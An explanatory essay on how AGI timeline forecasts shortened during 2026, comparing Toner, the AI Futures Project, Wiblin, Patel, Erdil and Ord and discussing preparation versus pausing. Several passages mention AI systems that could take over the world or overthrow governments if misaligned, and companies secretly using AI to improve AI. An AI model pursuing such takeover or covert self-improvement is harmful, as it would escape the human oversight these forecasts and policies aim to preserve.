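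The AI Futures Project also argued that early preparation would make sense even if the crisis were 25, 50 or 100 years away. People now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power, borrowed less, prescribed fewer antibiotics and built more houses. The group conceded that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but denied that this makes early action worthless. Its examples are persuasive for measures whose benefits people could have predicted, but less so for AI systems that nobody can yet describe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made that objection, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for electricity or computers.

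In November 2025 members of both teams published the joint essay in *Asterisk*. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade. By this they meant roughly a system that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. They did not expect such a system by then, and thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. That sounds much more like the old long-timelines camp than like Toner's sceptics, who expect AGI in ten or twenty years. Even so, they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in calling for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, research on alignment and more government expertise. They all agreed that governments should also watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI rapidly.

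Toner's dates matter more for costly measures that would be mistakes if AI turned out to be a normal technology, such as requiring government approval for each new model. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a higher bar for interventions that restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They also argued that restricting the best models would gain little time, because freely downloadable models were only a few months behind.

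In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan had written of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." But by May 2026, he and Kapoor described government efforts on resilience as underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps supported. They warned that policymakers who did not invest heavily in resilience would be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

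## How the argument fared as forecasts shortened in 2026

Forecasts were already shortening again when 80,000 Hours released its January episode on why they had lengthened. In a follow-up recorded on 3 July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said the January episode was possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

His first example of the reversal is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. In December he tried the newest coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

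Karpathy's December remark was about programming and gave no date for AGI, so it doesn't show how far his timeline moved. People heard his October forecast of "a decade" as pessimistic, although it would have put him among the most optimistic in the old debate, which shows how much the meaning of a "long" timeline had changed.

The agents that impressed programmers that December ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning on the job. His best explanation was that more data and computing power had made errors at each step rarer, until long chains of steps began to succeed. Small gains in reliability can have this effect. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so 90% of the time.

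In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. An automated coder is AI so good at software engineering that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. That is a lower bar than AGI, so these dates aren't directly comparable to the AGI medians of 2030 and 2035 that the two had given in November 2025.

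In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's simplest version assumed that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives spring 2028. Methods based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI could complete gave similar dates. The uplift estimates drew partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, who the group thought probably overstated how much AI helped them.

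### A year shorter, with the mid-2030s still possible

By July, Wiblin's timeline to AGI had shortened by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who followed the subject closely. In January he had thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2029 or 2030, and would have been shocked to see it in 2027. In July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible.

Useful agents had arrived about a year before Wiblin expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company adopted. Wiblin also withdrew part of his January argument about the cost of longer thinking time. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI completed tasks for about 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer.

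Wiblin gave less weight to the field's most-watched graph, because he had expected its trend to continue and because it mainly covers programming, the work AI does best. The graph comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it half the time. The best models had reached 12 to 24 hours, and the figure was doubling every four months.

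The main evidence for later dates came from messier tasks. Three weeks after her essay on timelines, Toner had published a post asking how good AI would get at tasks beyond mathematics and coding. The company Andon Labs tested this by putting AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and let the bank balance fall from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin counted the experiment as a partial success because most new cafés run by people also fail, but AI was clearly much worse at running a café than at programming.

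Wiblin gave four reasons why AGI might still take until the mid-2030s:

1. Nobody knows how many of a human researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people.
2. Current models may lack essential abilities that existing methods can't easily teach, such as original insight or learning from few examples.
3. Training on problems with checkable answers may improve other kinds of work only a little.
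4. Even complete automation of AI research may not speed up progress much if there are too few chips for experiments.

He thought these questions explained most of the disagreement between people who expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2028 and people who thought it was 15 to 25 years away.

### The November forecasts

The largest revisions came in November, after METR staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance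 of such a speed-up by November.

All the authors now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

This was a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not establish why its earlier model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations supported the change. One, based on staff reports of their own productivity, gave mid 2028. Another, based on how far Anthropic had automated its research tasks, gave late 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.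 Mowshowitz also thought that many people were belatedly accepting what AI companies had been saying for months about their own progress.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress, and the results gave some reason to take the companies' statements more seriously than before. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and it would have been safer to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18. That record is evidence about forecasts over a year or two, but it can't show whether the same people are right about the harder steps that may remain before AGI.

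Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts had influenced the bearish mood of 2025, also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this partly on AI's progress in fields where software can check answers, and on what that progress implied for AI research. Wiblin had treated a mathematical breakthrough in May as ambiguous evidence. He already expected AI to be very good at mathematics, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power the result took, so he paid more attention to messy tasks such as running a café. Their forecasts therefore differ partly because they disagree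 about how well progress in mathematics predicts progress towards AGI.

Ege Erdil remained the best-known forecaster with a late date. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises his 27 November debate with Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

### What "long" covers now

The forecasts concern different events, so the gaps between them partly reflect different definitions.

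| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Years away in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | About 1 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | About 3 |
| Metaculus | AGI | April 2030 | 3.4 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | About 12 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | About 14 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Wide agreement that AGI exists | Median 2050 | About 24 |

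Among people who follow AI closely, "long" now means roughly 12 to 15 years. That is still within Toner's "decade or two", but nearer the bottom of her range than in 2025, when Erdil's median for automating remote work was 2045. Erdil's newer date, for "full automation", is five years earlier. If "full automation" includes physical work as well, Erdil's forecast has shortened by more than five years.

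The median also obscures how much probability Erdil, the usual example of a forecaster with long timelines, gives to early dates. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it is more competent than any human expert, at around 20%. Karnofsky's 2016 post had defended a 10% chance of a less demanding event, and over 20 years rather than two.

Outside this group the word has changed less, as the expert panel's median of 2050 shows, though that survey came before the November revisions.

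### Three years or fifteen

Patel wrote that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on far more than he had expected. Neither thought their probabilities of an early explosion were hugely different, and both thought society needed a workable plan in either case. Their shared view is close to Toner's conclusion, although their central dates are 13 years apart.

They could agree that a plan is necessary and still need different plans, as the illustrative lognormal curve from the earlier calculation shows. If a government postpones a ten-year project by five years, there is a 19% chance that the delay makes the project too late when the median wait is 15 years. When the median is three years, the chance is only 4%, because the project would probably have been too late anyway. The pattern reverses for a three-year project that starts a year late, with a 14% chance at a median of three years and a 3% chance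 at a median of 15.

Either date is therefore a reason to start some work now, as Toner argued. If the later date is right, delay does the most harm to slow work such as training auditors or founding a research field, whereas if the earlier one is right, it does the most harm to measures that can work within a few years.

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends that planners have "broad timelines", a wide spread of probability over many years, rather than choose between the dates. He uses Toner's essay to show that experts on both sides have shortened their timelines in response to the evidence but still disagree. Because so many well-informed people disagree, he argues, nobody can reasonably be confident of a narrow range.

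The forecasters' uncertainty supports Ord. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his distribution put a 28% chance on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later terms. On those odds, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have an almost two-thirds chance of preparing for the wrong one.

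Ord's own median forecast is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He warns ministers that such uncertainty doesn't entitle them to believe whichever date suits them. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't. Waiting for certainty would fail too, because it will probably come too late for most useful responses.

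He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety may hedge so much that they are betting on an early date.

If transformative AI comes late, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and mass unemployment may have made voters demand regulation. Ord therefore gives less weight to plans that depend on today's officials and companies, and more to slow projects such as books, doctorates and new organisations. He co-founded one such organisation, Giving What We Can, in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and after 17 years more than 10,000 people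 had joined.

He calculates that a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time.

One reader of the essay accepted the wide distribution of possible timelines but still thought most people should focus on short ones. They put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader argued that work on short timelines is easier to plan because less will have changed, and that it matters more because early arrival is more dangerous. They added that such work tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival is often less useful if AI comes early.

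Part of this disagreement is about probabilities. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, and a quick alternative would certainly finish in time, the slow project is better only if it is worth more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much. That means more than 1.25 times as much at Ord's 20%, twice as much at the reader's 50%, and ten times as much at 90%. Someone with an unusually good slow project might rationally continue at 50%, but few projects would be worth continuing at 90%.

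The other part is how much good a given effort does if AI comes early rather than late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, calls this "leverage" and separates it from the probability of each date. It disputes the assumption that leverage is always higher if AI comes early. Ord grants that AI safety work is more valuable now because so few people do it, but he wants the whole community to cover a range of dates, so that one person can work on a two-year project while another starts a ten-year one.

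### From preparing to slowing down

Another reader of Ord's essay complained that people were putting too little effort into making timelines longer. By July, Wiblin was moving in that direction. He repeated the conclusion he had drawn from Toner in January, that even AGI in 2036 would leave very little time to prepare, and said he would go further. In 2023 he had decided not to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he now thought the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the downsides. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all said they wanted the world to be able to coordinate a pause if evidence showed it was necessary.

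A slowdown would delay AGI, whereas Toner takes its arrival date as given in her essay and asks people to be ready for it. The case for a slowdown also depends more on the forecast than the case for audits or whistleblower protection does, because stopping development has major downsides even if the danger turns out to be decades away.

In November several people argued that those drawbacks were worth accepting. Lifland and colleagues thought companies were not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe by 2027, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a one-in-three chance that without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wanted to pause work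 on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment had caught up.

Patel headed the November debate with the objection that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that view, an early pause could use up political support before the public sees why it is necessary. But waiting for clearer evidence risks acting too late if Christiano is right about the coming year.

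Mowshowitz considered a plan bad if it needed more time than 2027 might allow, or if it had no fallback in case the crucial events came later. He had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027, and concluded that people needed more time.

A successful slowdown would make the forecasts harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause could prevent the predicted events without showing that the predictions were wrong. Ord had already warned that most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.
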